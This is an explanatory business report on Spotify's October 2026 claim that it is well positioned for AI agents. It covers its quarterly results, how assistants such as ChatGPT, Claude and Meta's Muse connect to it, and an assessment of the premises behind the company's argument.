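# Spotify's claim that it is well positioned for AI agents

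## What Spotify said in October 2026

Spotify is a Swedish company that streams music, podcasts and audiobooks. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 788 million monthly active users, meaning people who used the service at least once in the month, whether or not they paid. On 22 October 2026, the day Spotify published its results for that quarter, co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors that the company is "unusually well positioned for the age of agentic AI", as Yildirim (2026) reported in the Gizmodo article *Spotify Claims It Is 'Unusually Well-Positioned' for an Agentic AI Takeover*. Agentic AI is the industry's term for AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf.

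The remark addresses the concern that people may ask an agent for music rather than open Spotify's app, which could let the company that runs the agent come between Spotify and its customers. Business writers call this disintermediation. Söderström expects agents to bring listeners to Spotify instead.

### How Spotify makes money

Anyone can use Spotify for free with ads. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to hear music without ads and play any song on demand. According to Morningstar's *Spotify Technology SA*, a company profile for investors, free users get a similar catalogue but less control over what plays. At the end of September 2026, Spotify had 306 million subscribers and 499 million free listeners. Together these exceed its 788 million monthly active users because subscribers who play nothing in a given month don't count as active.

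About 90% of Spotify's revenue comes from subscribers. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Q3 2026*, puts subscription revenue for the quarter at €4.487 billion and advertising revenue at €482 million, or about €15 per subscriber and €1 per free listener. Subscriptions also had a higher gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service), at 34.5% against 18.7% for advertising, according to 杨 (2026), in *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews. On those figures, subscriptions supplied well over nine-tenths of gross profit. An agent that brings Spotify free listeners therefore adds little to its profit unless some of them subscribe.

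Spotify owns almost none of the music it streams. It licenses recordings and songs from record labels, publishers and other rights holders, who receive most of the revenue. With a company-wide gross margin of 33.0%, Spotify spent €67 of every €100 in revenue on direct costs, mostly royalties. Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music license much the same catalogue, so a listener can leave Spotify without losing access to much music. Podcasts don't keep listeners on Spotify either, since Morningstar describes them as non-exclusive and usually free on other platforms.

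Rivals cannot license Spotify's taste data, its record of what each person plays, skips, saves and searches for. Spotify's recommender uses that record to predict what a listener will want and ranks the catalogue accordingly. Apple and other rivals hold similar records, but of their own customers' listening. Spotify's leaders had already made taste the centre of their pitch at an investor day in May 2026. According to Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026), they proposed to build a "large taste model" and expected AI to make the company much more profitable over the following four years.

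### The quarter's results

The company's figures for July to September, with its forecast for the rest of the year, were as follows.

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 788 million | 818 million |
| Subscribers | 306 million | 316 million |
| Revenue | €4.97 billion | €5.2 billion |
| Gross margin | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| Operating income | €672 million | €820 million |

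*Spotify's direct ad sales drop €53m as biddable channels drive 9% growth* (Rijo, 2026) compared Spotify's third-quarter results with the forecasts the company had issued three months before. The number of users matched the forecast exactly, subscribers exceeded it by one million, and operating income, the profit before interest and tax, exceeded it by €2 million. Revenue grew 16% from a year earlier. The gross margin was the company's highest for a third quarter, up from 31.6% in the same quarter of the previous year.

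Some results were weaker. Operating expenses rose 26% to €967 million, faster than revenue, which 杨 attributes mainly to marketing and spending on cloud computing and AI. Net income fell from €899 million to €518 million, largely because a tax benefit and an accounting gain that lifted the 2025 figure did not recur, according to Rijo. Revenue was slightly below the €4.98 billion analysts had expected, and earnings per share were €2.48 rather than the expected €2.80, according to *Spotify forecasts fourth-quarter profit above estimates on AI bets*, a Reuters story carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL.

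The forecast pleased investors more. Spotify expects operating income of €820 million and 316 million subscribers, above analysts' average estimates of €813.4 million and 314.7 million. The forecast is still demanding. Spotify had 777 million users in the second quarter (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*), so it gained 11 million in the third. It expects to gain 30 million in the fourth, which includes the holiday season.

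Spotify's shares rose before the New York market opened, by nearly 4% according to Reuters, and by 6.98%, to $562, according to an Investing.com figure that Rijo cites. The stock had lost about 6% since the start of the year. The profit forecast is enough to explain this, so the rise doesn't show what investors think about agents. Reuters connected Spotify's growth with AI features in Spotify's own app, not with agents. These were AI DJ, which plays a personalised mix with spoken commentary, and playlists that users request by describing a mood.

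### Agents, assistants and connectors

Söderström's claim is about outside assistants, which are assistants or agents from other companies, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Muse. All three already work with Spotify. A connector links an assistant to Spotify and lets it send requests once the user has authorised the connector.

Suppose someone using ChatGPT to plan their training for a ten-kilometre race asks it for a running playlist. ChatGPT could name some fast songs from general knowledge, but Spotify does not give it the runner's listening history. So the request goes through the connector, Spotify's recommender chooses the songs, and the runner listens on Spotify. Söderström used a more elaborate version of this example on the call. According to EconoTimes' *Spotify Aims to Handle Music Requests Routed Through AI Assistants* (2026), the running mix would draw on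 the listener's favourites as far back as 2008, the year Spotify launched. Spotify could group the songs by key and tempo and change their speed to suit the runner's stride.

Calling an assistant an "agent" is a stretch if it only relays one sentence to Spotify. Muse is closer to the full meaning of the word in the use Spotify has promoted, making playlists around a person's daily routine. Spotify also has its own agent, which takes requests from outside assistants. Söderström described the product as "an intelligent media service encapsulated as an agent", which people can use in Spotify's app or through someone else's agent. On the company's February call, he had spoken of building an "agentic media platform". In October he presented his new description as an explanation of that phrase and conceded that he may have sounded a little abstract in February.

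### The claim and the reasons for it

A listed company holds an earnings call each quarter when it publishes its results. Executives make opening remarks and then take questions, mostly from analysts whose clients own the shares or might buy them. Anyone can listen, including reporters, but the call is meant for investors. Spotify's February 2026 call followed this pattern. In Complete Music Update's *Spotify Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Bryan Goldberg, the head of investor relations, introduces the executives and warns that their forward-looking statements rest on current expectations and carry risks. Companies give this warning because American securities law then offers them some protection if their forecasts turn out wrong.

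The law forbids executives to mislead shareholders about material facts, so Spotify's revenue and subscriber figures deserve a good deal of confidence. "Well positioned" warrants more caution, because it is a judgement about the future from someone whose job includes persuading shareholders that the company has good prospects. Yildirim notes that the companies building agents, and their admirers on Wall Street, expect agents to disrupt the business models of most industries. Investors who believe that will want to know why Spotify should be an exception. Söderström told them that the company was "turning the growth of agents into a tailwind rather than a headwind".

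The press accounts of the call contain four reasons:

- People want to hand chores to AI, but they want to experience entertainment themselves.
- An outside assistant gives listeners another way to reach Spotify, while Spotify's own systems still choose and play the audio.
- Spotify uses its taste data to answer each request and does not pass that data to the assistant.
- The requests reveal interests that Spotify would not otherwise have known about, which Söderström called "a positive data loop for Spotify".

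Yildirim treats the second reason as the most important, which is that agents offer an extra route to listeners while leaving Spotify's direct relationship with them intact. Söderström also reported "really good adoption" of Spotify inside agents, but neither press account gives a figure.

The plan extends beyond music. Some assistants can already generate a personal podcast episode, such as a summary of class notes before an exam, and compatible agents can save it privately to the user's Spotify library. Söderström wants to take that integration further. EconoTimes reports another of his examples, a recap of an audiobook up to the point where the listener stopped.

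"Unusually" implies a comparison, and the four reasons do not all support the same one. People want to hear music for themselves, which distinguishes Spotify from businesses whose work an agent could do, such as filling in forms or comparing prices, but not from Apple Music, which sells the same kind of experience. To claim an advantage over other music services, Söderström has to rely on the taste data and what the requests add to it.

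### "From any agent" and "favorite music platform"

Söderström said Spotify's goal is to be "the media service that you use from any agent". Gizmodo wrote under its headline that Spotify wants to be "your favorite AI agent's favorite music platform", but that phrase is the journalist's, and it changes Söderström's claim.

Söderström's sentence is about listeners who already prefer Spotify. They should be able to reach it from ChatGPT, Claude or any later agent, which requires a working connector to each. Gizmodo's version attributes the preference to the agent instead. That would matter most when a user asks for music without naming a service, because the assistant must then use a default service, and the company that runs the assistant has a say in which one. Building connectors to these assistants doesn't guarantee that Spotify will be the default in any of them.

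Söderström said "the media service", not "a media service", which could express the larger ambition that people use Spotify and no rival, whichever agent they talk to. But he was stating a goal, and the press accounts name existing integrations with three assistants. "Media" is also broader than Gizmodo's "music", and includes the podcasts and audiobooks that Söderström wants people to request in the same way.

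## How a music request passes from an assistant to Spotify

When the runner in the earlier example asks ChatGPT for a running playlist, ChatGPT sends Spotify a short message. The content of that message affects how much of the song selection is left to Spotify.

### Linking the accounts

The runner first has to let ChatGPT use their Spotify account. According to Spotify's announcement of the integration, ChatGPT asks users to connect the first time they mention Spotify in a prompt. *You can now connect your Spotify account to ChatGPT* (Forristal, 2025) describes a button at the bottom of the page labeled "Use Spotify for this answer". Claude users connect their accounts under "Connectors" in the settings, according to RouteNote's *Claude becomes Spotify’s latest AI partner for music discovery*. Muse users can ask Muse to connect their accounts, according to *Már a Spotifyt is kezeli a Meta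 Muse, ha elég bátor valaki* from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.

Links of this kind usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user on another without learning the user's password. The runner signs in on Spotify's own page and approves a list of permissions, such as reading saved songs or creating playlists. Spotify then issues a token, a long string of characters that the assistant attaches to every later request. Spotify uses the token to identify the account and check what the assistant may do with it. Disconnecting the account cancels the permission.

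Spotify (2026) documents this pattern for Save to Spotify, a small program that lets agents upload audio. The user logs in through a browser, and the program then stores a token and renews it automatically. An agent cannot complete the login alone, so a person has to approve the connection at least once.

Reports conflict on what data the link shares. Forristal wrote that it gives ChatGPT access to data such as the user's likes and listening history, but Söderström said a year later that partner agents do not receive Spotify's listener data.

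Since March 2026, anyone using ChatGPT has been able to play song previews and full podcast episodes from Spotify without logging in to Spotify. But without a linked account, Spotify has no listening history for the person asking, so it cannot tailor a running mix to them.

### Turning a sentence into a tool call

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to search Spotify's catalogue or start a song. The connector gives the model a list of operations that Spotify will accept, with a description of each and the information it requires. When a request matches one of them, the model writes a structured instruction, known as a tool call, instead of an ordinary reply. The assistant's software sends that instruction to Spotify along with the token, then passes Spotify's response back to the model.

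For the runner, the instruction might name an operation that makes playlists and describe the music, such as upbeat songs for an hour's run at 170 beats per minute. If the training plan earlier in the conversation gives the run's length and pace, ChatGPT can use those without the runner having to type them. In a similar example from Spotify's announcement, someone planning a weekend road trip in ChatGPT asks for a soundtrack. Spotify advises users to mention a genre, mood or artist for better results.

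The assistant influences the music even when Spotify picks every song. If ChatGPT leaves the pace out of its instruction, Spotify's recommender can't account for it. The assistant has even more influence if it names particular songs, because Spotify then only has to look them up.

PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, reports that Anthropic built Claude's system for outside services on the Model Context Protocol, which sets the format of these messages. Anthropic introduced this open standard in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. Developers describe their tools in a common form, so they don't have to design a new connection for each assistant. Beehiiv, a newsletter company, used the protocol to connect to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in March 2026. Spotify does not name a protocol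 in its announcements for ChatGPT or Claude.

A shared standard makes it easier for Spotify to pursue its goal of being available from any agent, but it does the same for other media companies. Anthropic's *Nuovi connettori su Claude per tutti i giorni* (2026) reported more than 200 connectors in Claude's directory. The post, published the day Spotify launched on Claude, listed Audible among the new connectors. Audible is Amazon's audiobook service and competes with Spotify for audiobook listeners.

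### Choosing the songs

Once the instruction reaches Spotify, the recommender combines it with the runner's taste data and ranks possible tracks. In the Claude integration, according to PPC Land, Claude interprets the request and Spotify's existing systems personalise the result. The connection does not appear to use a new recommendation model.

The result also depends on whether the runner pays for Spotify. In ChatGPT, free Spotify users can get existing playlists, such as New Music Friday and Discover Weekly, a personal selection that Spotify refreshes each week. Subscribers to Spotify Premium, the paid service, can have Spotify turn a detailed prompt into a new set of tracks.

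Claude's version offers a little more. Free users get recommendations that reflect their listening history, but only Premium users can describe a mood and get a playlist to match. PPC Land likens this to Prompted Playlist, a feature in Spotify's app that reached Premium users in the United States and Canada in January 2026. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* explains that such playlists draw on years of a person's listening and a chatbot's general knowledge.

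A Premium user can therefore get a similar playlist in Spotify's own app as through Claude. For them, the connector's main benefit is convenience, along with any useful details Claude picks up from the conversation.

### Playing the result

Spotify sends its selection back through the connector, and the assistant displays it in the chat. In ChatGPT, tapping a track opens the Spotify app, where the listener can play it. In Claude, according to Spotify's announcement, listeners can preview or save what they find, play it inside Claude, or open it in the app. PPC Land notes that Spotify did not specify how playback inside Claude works technically.

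Claude also supports Spotify Connect, which controls playback across phones, laptops, speakers and other hardware. Spotify says Connect works on more than 2,000 devices. The runner could make a playlist with Claude on a laptop, then move playback to a phone without leaving the conversation.

### How much of the running mix exists

Söderström's running mix is more than a playlist of fast songs, because Spotify would also group the songs by key and change their speed to match the runner's cadence, the number of steps taken per minute. At 170 steps per minute, a song with 170 beats per minute has one beat for each step, and a song with 85 has one for every second step. Few of a runner's favourite songs will match exactly, so most would need adjusting. A song at 160 beats per minute would have to play 170/160, or 1.0625, times as fast, so four minutes of music would last about three minutes and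 46 seconds. Speeding up a recording in the simplest way also raises its pitch, in this case by about a semitone, though software can correct for that. Grouping by key helps the songs follow one another more smoothly, since their keys are the same or related, and DJs often order their sets with this in mind.

A Premium subscriber can already get part of this by asking ChatGPT or Claude for a running playlist that reflects their taste. Spotify's app comes closer to the rest of the example with Running Mode, introduced on 30 July 2026 and described in *Spotify's getting a cool new feature for runners* (Kerns, 2026). The runner starts from one of 25 presets, then sets the type of music, playlist length and tempo. Spotify can also insert audio cues between tracks. At launch, Running Mode was available only to Premium subscribers on iOS in selected markets, including the United States.

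The runner has to choose the tempo in Running Mode. Kerns doesn't mention measuring cadence or changing the speed of a recording. Spotify would need to get the runner's cadence from a watch, a phone sensor or the runner to match music to it.

Using favourites from 2008 is the most believable part of the example, since Prompted Playlists already use years of listening data. However, only someone who joined Spotify in its first year would have a record that long. Söderström described speed changes, grouping by key and matching to cadence for requests through an assistant, but Spotify lists none of these functions in its announcements for ChatGPT and Claude, and EconoTimes reports no launch date for them.

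Söderström's audiobook example is closer to an existing product, Recaps, which Spotify had already begun testing. Recaps are short audio summaries of the part of a book the listener has heard. A button on the audiobook's page plays the summary, which first becomes available after 15 to 20 minutes of listening. The test started on iOS with a limited number of English-language titles. In Söderström's example, people would ask an assistant for the recap instead of pressing the button.

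### ChatGPT, Claude and Muse compared

The Muse integration is the newest of the three and lets the outside assistant do the most. *Spotify just gave Meta Muse the keys to your music* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Muse can play music, podcasts and audiobooks, save tracks, and build or edit playlists. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) gives Muse's prices and availability.

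| | ChatGPT | Claude | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration announced | 6 October 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 23 September 2026 |
| Main functions | Finds songs, albums, playlists and podcasts; recommends by mood or theme | Recommends and saves music and podcasts; controls Spotify on other devices | Plays and saves audio; edits playlists; makes personal podcasts; schedules playback |
| Free Spotify users | Existing playlists | Recommendations from listening history | No separate terms reported |
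| Premium users | New selections from detailed prompts | Also playlists from a described mood | No separate terms reported |
| Assistant plans | Free, Plus and Pro | Free, Pro and Max | Free, or $20 or $100 a month |
| Countries | 145 at launch; more added in December 2025, including the UK and the EU | Worldwide | United States at launch |
| Devices | Web, iOS and Android | Web, iOS, Android and desktop | Web, iOS and Android |

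The ChatGPT integration began in English and added French, Italian, German, Spanish and Portuguese in March 2026. People can use Spotify in ChatGPT or Claude with a free Spotify account and a free assistant account. Muse also has a free tier, which a Meta executive told Axios would be enough for the vast majority of users. Keverenge reports no difference between what free and paying Spotify users can do in Muse, although the usual limits on free Spotify accounts presumably still apply.

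Over the year, Spotify moved from supplying recommendations to letting outside assistants operate more of its service. At launch, the ChatGPT version found music, then sent the listener to Spotify's app. Claude can control Spotify on other devices, and Muse can rearrange playlists and decide when to start them. A listener who uses Muse this way may open Spotify's app less often, even though Spotify still provides the music.

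Assistants other than Söderström's three examples also work with Spotify. According to Google's support pages, Gemini can find and play music on Spotify, iHeartRadio and Pandora. Users can ask for an album, an artist, lyrics they remember, or music for an activity. Gemini can play a specific song only if the user's subscription to the music service supports on-demand playback. While Gemini works with several music services, Keverenge found no major music-streaming service other than Spotify in Muse when the Spotify integration launched.

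### Calendars and scheduled playback in Muse

Meta designed Muse to work for longer and with less prompting than a typical chatbot. According to Axios, it runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's data centres. It also has a built-in browser that the user can watch. Keverenge lists Muse's connectors to services such as Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook and the fitness company Peloton.

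These other connectors let Muse use information that the user didn't type into the music request. In Spotify's example, Muse finds a road trip in the user's calendar, builds a playlist of Spotify music around the destination, and sends Spotify the instruction to play it when the user leaves.

With the same arrangement, if the runner's calendar shows a run at seven on Tuesday morning, Muse could prepare a workout playlist and start it then. It could also play music for concentration when a block of work begins. The user sets up the routine once instead of asking every day.

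Keverenge thinks the real attraction is the scheduling and the links between apps, because Spotify already has plenty of AI tools for finding music. That seems right. Spotify can make a playlist for a run without help, but the time of the run is in a calendar that its main app does not normally read.

Spotify's *Meet Studio* describes a desktop app that, like Muse, can run scheduled tasks, such as starting new podcast episodes on a bedroom speaker at seven in the morning or making a playlist of new releases every Friday. With permission, Studio can also read the user's email and calendar. But Studio's scheduled tasks run only when the user's computer is on. Muse should not have that limitation, because it runs in Meta's data centres.

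Spotify was still offering Studio as a research preview to selected Premium subscribers aged 18 and over with Macs. Studio shows that Spotify does not intend to leave all of this kind of work to outside agents.

### Spotify's own assistant

Spotify also put a conversational assistant in its main app. *Spotify is putting a conversational chatbot right inside its app* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes the assistant, Talk to Spotify, which the company announced on 14 July 2026. Listeners type or speak to it, and can ask for artists they haven't heard before, then tell it to save a song or play more of the same. It also answers factual questions, such as when an album came out, and ones about the listener's own habits, such as which genres they have played most recently.

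Spotify gradually released its own conversational assistant as a beta on iOS and Android. It was available only in English, to Premium users aged 18 and over in the United States, Ireland and Sweden. So in July 2026, far fewer people could use it than could use Spotify through ChatGPT or Claude.

Listeners use Talk to Spotify directly, while outside assistants send requests to the Spotify agent that Söderström described to investors. That agent chooses the music, whereas in an ordinary search connection the assistant would choose the songs and use Spotify to find each one. If ChatGPT sends a request for "music for a tempo run", Spotify's agent has to interpret the phrase and compare it with the runner's tastes.

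Söderström spoke as though one agent served both routes, but Yildirim does not say whether Talk to Spotify and the agent that answers ChatGPT, Claude and Muse are the same software. The ChatGPT and Claude integrations launched before Talk to Spotify, so neither can have depended on it at first. Söderström's description may fit the design Spotify is working towards better than it fits each existing connector.

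### Personal podcasts

Spotify completes a music request by choosing from its catalogue. With a personal podcast, the outside agent makes the audio, and Spotify stores and plays it.

On a desktop computer, this works through Save to Spotify, which the company released as a beta in May 2026. Spotify designed it for agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which people mainly use for programming, and the more general OpenClaw. The user installs the program, signs in to Spotify through a browser and tells the agent what the episode should cover.

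Suppose a student wants to revise for an exam while running. The agent reads the class notes, writes a script and uses a text-to-speech program to turn it into an audio file. It then saves the file with Save to Spotify, which does not generate audio itself. PPC Land's *How to save AI generated audio to Spotify with a CLI tool* stresses this point because Spotify's talk of agents generating and saving podcasts suggests a single action.

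In the second step, the agent runs an upload command with the file name and a title. The command sends the audio to Spotify and creates an episode in the user's most recent show, unless the agent specifies another. If the user has no show, the program creates one. The agent then checks whether Spotify has finished processing the file, which usually takes a few minutes at most. The student can then play the episode from their library on any device that runs Spotify.

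Both free and Premium users can save these private episodes, subject to eligibility and usage limits. The installation makes this version better suited to people who already use coding agents than to most of Spotify's audience. Muse is simpler because it can create personal podcasts from a user's notes and briefings through conversation. Studio, Spotify's own agent, can also produce them, so its users do not need a separate text-to-speech program.

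A personal podcast about class notes need not use Spotify's taste data. The episode gives the student a reason to open Spotify's app, but another company's system may have written and voiced all of it. Agents can lead listeners back to Spotify's catalogue by adding references to songs and other items on the service, and they can also add chapters, pictures and web links. In its documentation, Spotify tells agents to prefer a Spotify reference whenever the item the listener is meant to open is already on the service.

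## The case that agents will help Spotify

A connector lets another company's software do part of what people used to do in Spotify's own app. Söderström argues that Spotify gives up little and gets more listening in return. His argument has four premises. The first three must all be true for agents to help Spotify, and the fourth would make the benefit grow over time.

### People want to do their own listening

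EconoTimes reports that on the October call, Söderström distinguished everyday tasks that people would rather avoid from entertainment, which they want to experience themselves. An agent can spare someone the tedium of renewing their car insurance, but they would gain nothing from having it listen to an album for them. Demand for music should therefore survive even if agents become very capable.

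The conclusion follows only if listening doesn't fall much as people use agents more. That seems likely, though time spent talking to an assistant could replace some listening. But choosing music is separate from listening to it, and some people find choosing a chore. Yildirim says Spotify is betting that people will still want to consume entertainment themselves, even if assistants increasingly decide what they hear. The first premise could therefore be true whether listeners or assistants pick the songs.

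Spotify's subscription model helps explain why it welcomes agents that some other companies keep out. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, and Yildirim notes that privacy and security were among Amazon's stated reasons. A shop also loses the chance to show customers ads and suggest other goods when they send an agent. Spotify loses less, because a subscriber who asks Muse for an album pays the same as one who opens the app. But Spotify earns money from free listeners only if they hear or see ads.

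### An assistant is one more place to reach Spotify

If a subscriber asks Claude for a playlist they would otherwise have made in Spotify's app, Spotify earns nothing extra. For the second premise to support the case, assistants have to lead to additional listening or keep some people from cancelling.

Söderström explained the reasoning in November 2025, when asked about televisions. He said that once people use Spotify in more situations, they listen for longer and on more days of the month, and are more likely to stay (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He expects free listeners who play more to become subscribers eventually.

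Small changes in how long subscribers stay are worth a lot to Spotify. In February 2026, Spotify described its cancellation rate only as low, so this example assumes 2% a month. At that rate, the average subscriber stays for 50 months (1/0.02). If the convenience of assistants cut the rate to 1.9%, the average would rise to about 52.6 months. At the third quarter's prices and margins, a subscriber brings in about €4.90 a month, of which about €1.70 is gross profit. The extra 2.6 months would add about €4.40 in gross profit per subscriber, or more than €1.3 billion across 306 million subscribers over the years they stay.

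Spotify might also save some money. Söderström told investors in August 2026 that AI features add a cost for each user, because the company pays for computing every time someone makes a request. When the conversation happens in ChatGPT, OpenAI pays for that part of the computing. Spotify still pays to run its recommender and its own agent, so the saving may be small.

### Spotify keeps the choice of audio and its taste data

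Söderström said that agents would bring requests to Spotify's systems, which would "do the reasoning over everything we know about you" and decide what to play. This must mean that Spotify gives listeners something the assistant could not easily get elsewhere.

Spotify can keep its listening records to itself, which prevents the company behind the assistant from using them to train its own recommender. Choosing the songs also protects Spotify, because a good playlist gives users a reason to stay. If the assistant chose the songs and used Spotify only to find the recordings, any service with the same catalogue could replace Spotify.

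If someone who had used Spotify for ten years switched to a rival, the rival could supply nearly all the same songs for a running mix, but it would start out knowing less about which ones they like. This advantage is weaker with new listeners, about whom Spotify knows as little as anyone else. It also depends on Spotify choosing songs noticeably better than the assistant could on its own.

### Requests teach Spotify more about listeners

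The fourth premise, the data loop, requires that requests made in conversation contain useful information that plays and skips do not, and that the assistant pass enough of it on to Spotify. Without the data loop, agents could still help Spotify, but they would not add to its advantage over other music services.

All four premises depend on the assumption that the request reaches Spotify. This is reasonable for existing subscribers, who already pay for the service and have little reason to link a different one. It is a less safe assumption for people with no music subscription, whom Spotify would most like to gain.

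### How the argument developed

The second premise is the oldest. In November 2025, a month after the ChatGPT integration launched, Spotify's executives discussed a "ubiquity strategy". Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify leadership talk price hikes, the company's 'ubiquity strategy' and more* (2025) describes this as a long-term plan to be everywhere, including in the car and on the television, as part of an ambition to reach a billion paying users. Spotify said the ChatGPT integration extended the strategy "into the high growth agentic AI landscape", according to PPC Land's *Spotify surpasses 700 million users with €582m operating income in Q3* (2025).

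On that month's call, the analyst Justin Patterson asked what AI would do to the music business and how the ChatGPT integration fitted in. Söderström, who was then co-president, compared ChatGPT to Sonos speakers, cars and Google, as another place where Spotify's users already were. But he said people could ask ChatGPT for a wider range of things than most other platforms allowed, such as a playlist that combined ChatGPT's knowledge of current events with Spotify's knowledge of the listener's taste.

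Another analyst, Michael Morris, did ask whether a partner might draw people away from Spotify or build a competitor, but the partner was Netflix, which had agreed to carry 16 of Spotify's video podcasts. Söderström replied that creators decide where their shows appear, and that the extra distribution made Spotify's offer to them stronger. Alex Norström, now the other co-chief executive, had said earlier in the call that putting Spotify's shows on YouTube had led to more use of Spotify. That is evidence for the second premise, although Equibles records no figure for the effect. The effect also may not carry over to ChatGPT, because people can discover a show on YouTube and then follow it on Spotify, whereas a subscriber who gets a playlist through ChatGPT is already a Spotify customer.

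By February 2026 investors were more worried. Stephen Cahall of Wells Fargo pointed out that Spotify's shares had lost about a third of their value since the autumn. He said investors seemed to expect the company to be "negatively impacted from AI", and asked what they were missing. Christian Luiga, the chief financial officer, replied that Spotify had started preparing for AI years earlier. Söderström added little except that the company would invest with discipline.

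He had given a fuller answer in his opening remarks, which Complete Music Update transcribed. He argued that new technology usually disrupts an industry only when it makes a new business model possible, as when streaming disrupted music downloads. Consumer AI companies sell subscriptions and, increasingly, advertising, as Spotify already does. Jessica Reif Ehrlich of Bank of America then asked how Spotify planned to use AI, given the market's concern about existing business models. Söderström said Spotify had grown with each of four earlier changes: cheap broadband, smartphones, personalisation and the connected home. He said of such a change that "if you capture it, it's an opportunity, not a headwind".

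Neither answer shows that agents in particular will help. Two companies that sell subscriptions can still compete for the same customer. The four changes are encouraging, but any company still growing after 20 years will have survived some changes.

Spotify also introduced the phrase "agentic media platform" on the February call, with a narrower meaning than Söderström gave it in October. In February he described a service "that you can literally talk to", and his examples were AI DJ and Prompted Playlist, both in Spotify's own app. In October he added the second route, through another company's agent. He broadened the data loop in a similar way. In February he said that Spotify was learning from its own features which music people mean by phrases such as "workout music", and in October he applied the idea to requests from outside.

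Spotify held its first-quarter call on 28 April 2026, five days after launching on Claude. Executives emphasised the Claude and ChatGPT integrations, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Q1 users, revenue grow, stock falls on weak forecast* (2026). The reasoning had changed little since November. AlphaSense's *Spotify Technology S.A. Earnings* (2026) summarises it as being present on the platforms where users spend time.

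The last question that day came from the analyst William Packer. As Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports, he said that "investor concerns over AI disruption have increased" and asked about Spotify's "moats", or lasting defences, against three kinds of competitor:

- cheap services that offer only AI-generated music
- large technology platforms that give AI music away
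- new AI-first services that also carry the record labels' music.

Söderström said he preferred to speak of "fair advantages". The main one was Spotify's knowledge of taste, which he thought AI could not turn into a commodity "because it's not a fact, it's an opinion". Taste differs between people and regions, and it changes every week. He said a competitor that copied all of Spotify's user data would have an outdated model within two or three weeks. According to the summary in StatementDog's *Spotify Technology S.A. (SPOT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Spotify considered AI-made substitutes for music a smaller risk in Western markets.

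This answer became the third premise, but Packer had asked about services that might replace Spotify, and an assistant with a connector does not replace it. Spotify's taste data is a reason for the assistant to query Spotify rather than infer what a listener likes. It is a weaker reason to choose Spotify over Apple Music for a listener who has used both, since Apple also has a record of that person's taste.

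At its investor day on 21 May 2026, Spotify wanted to show Wall Street that it could keep up its momentum "in the agentic era", according to Axios. On the second-quarter call in August (transcribed in StatementDog's *Spotify Technology S.A. (SPOT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026), Söderström reviewed the day's four big ideas, none of which is about outside assistants. Spotify would move from recommending audio to generating it, with users in control. It would sell extras to the minority who use it most. It would also make listening more social, and Premium would offer more value and time well spent.

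Reif Ehrlich asked on the same call which products excited the executives most. Söderström listed many, including concert tickets, music videos, remixes and Talk to Spotify, but no connectors. The other questions in StatementDog's summary are about advertising, licences for AI music, slower user growth and the cost of AI.

In October, Söderström returned to one item on his list, the running mix. He told investors that Running Mode, which Spotify had begun releasing the week before, could match favourite songs to a runner's exact cadence, stretching their beats and mixing them together. Press coverage of the launch had described a simpler feature, in which the runner sets the tempo. If Söderström is right, his October example was mostly a product Spotify already had, and the new part was requesting it through an assistant. That makes the example more believable, although Spotify has not announced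 that an assistant can start Running Mode.

Spotify therefore had most of the elements of its case by August but had not yet made outside agents central to its pitch. The Muse integration followed in September, and in October Söderström combined these elements into one argument.

### The precedent of 2,000 devices

The best evidence for the argument is Spotify's history of putting its service on other companies' hardware. Daniel Ek, Spotify's founder and executive chairman, said on the February call that Spotify began building Connect in 2011, when every major technology company wanted customers to stay inside its own audio system. Spotify decided to work with all of them, which Ek called choosing "ubiquity over control", and by 2026 it ran on more than 2,000 devices from over 200 brands.

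The comparison with assistants holds in several respects. A listener has one account and one library everywhere, so each new device makes the same subscription more useful, and Spotify does not have to guess which device will win. Spotify has also worked with partners that compete with it, since Apple, Google and Amazon all sell their own music services. Its growth on Apple phones and Amazon speakers suggests that dependence on another company's product is not always fatal.

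Wide reach has also brought a lot of listening. In November 2025 Söderström said that 245 million people, or 34% of monthly active users, listened to Spotify in cars, and that this accounted for 15% of all listening hours. At least some of those hours were probably new to Spotify, since they would otherwise have gone to the radio. The effect on loyalty is harder to judge. Spotify sees people listen more and stay longer once they use it in more places, but the people most likely to buy and connect a good speaker are keen listeners, some of whom would have stayed anyway.

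The comparison with Connect is weaker where the assistant does more than a device does. A Connect user typically picks an album in Spotify's app and sends it to a speaker, which only plays it. ChatGPT interprets a user's request, and it also determines whether to use Spotify at all and how the result looks in the chat.

Smart speakers are a closer match to agents than ordinary speakers are, because they turn speech into a request, and because Amazon and Google make both the speakers and competing music services. But most requests are short commands, such as the name of a song or a radio station. An agent like Muse can decide that a person needs music for a seven o'clock run before they ask for it.

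Ek's phrase also fits the device strategy better than the October argument. On devices, Spotify accepted less control in return for wider reach, whereas Söderström says that with agents it can have the reach and still control the most important decision, what to play. The success of Connect does not prove this stronger claim, because nobody expected speakers to choose the music.

Connecting to devices was also slow, which protected Spotify because a new competitor would have needed agreements and engineering work with many manufacturers to match its 200 brands. Connecting to an assistant takes less work, especially if the assistant uses a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol, so Spotify's early start with ChatGPT, Claude and Muse may be worth less than its early start with speakers and cars.

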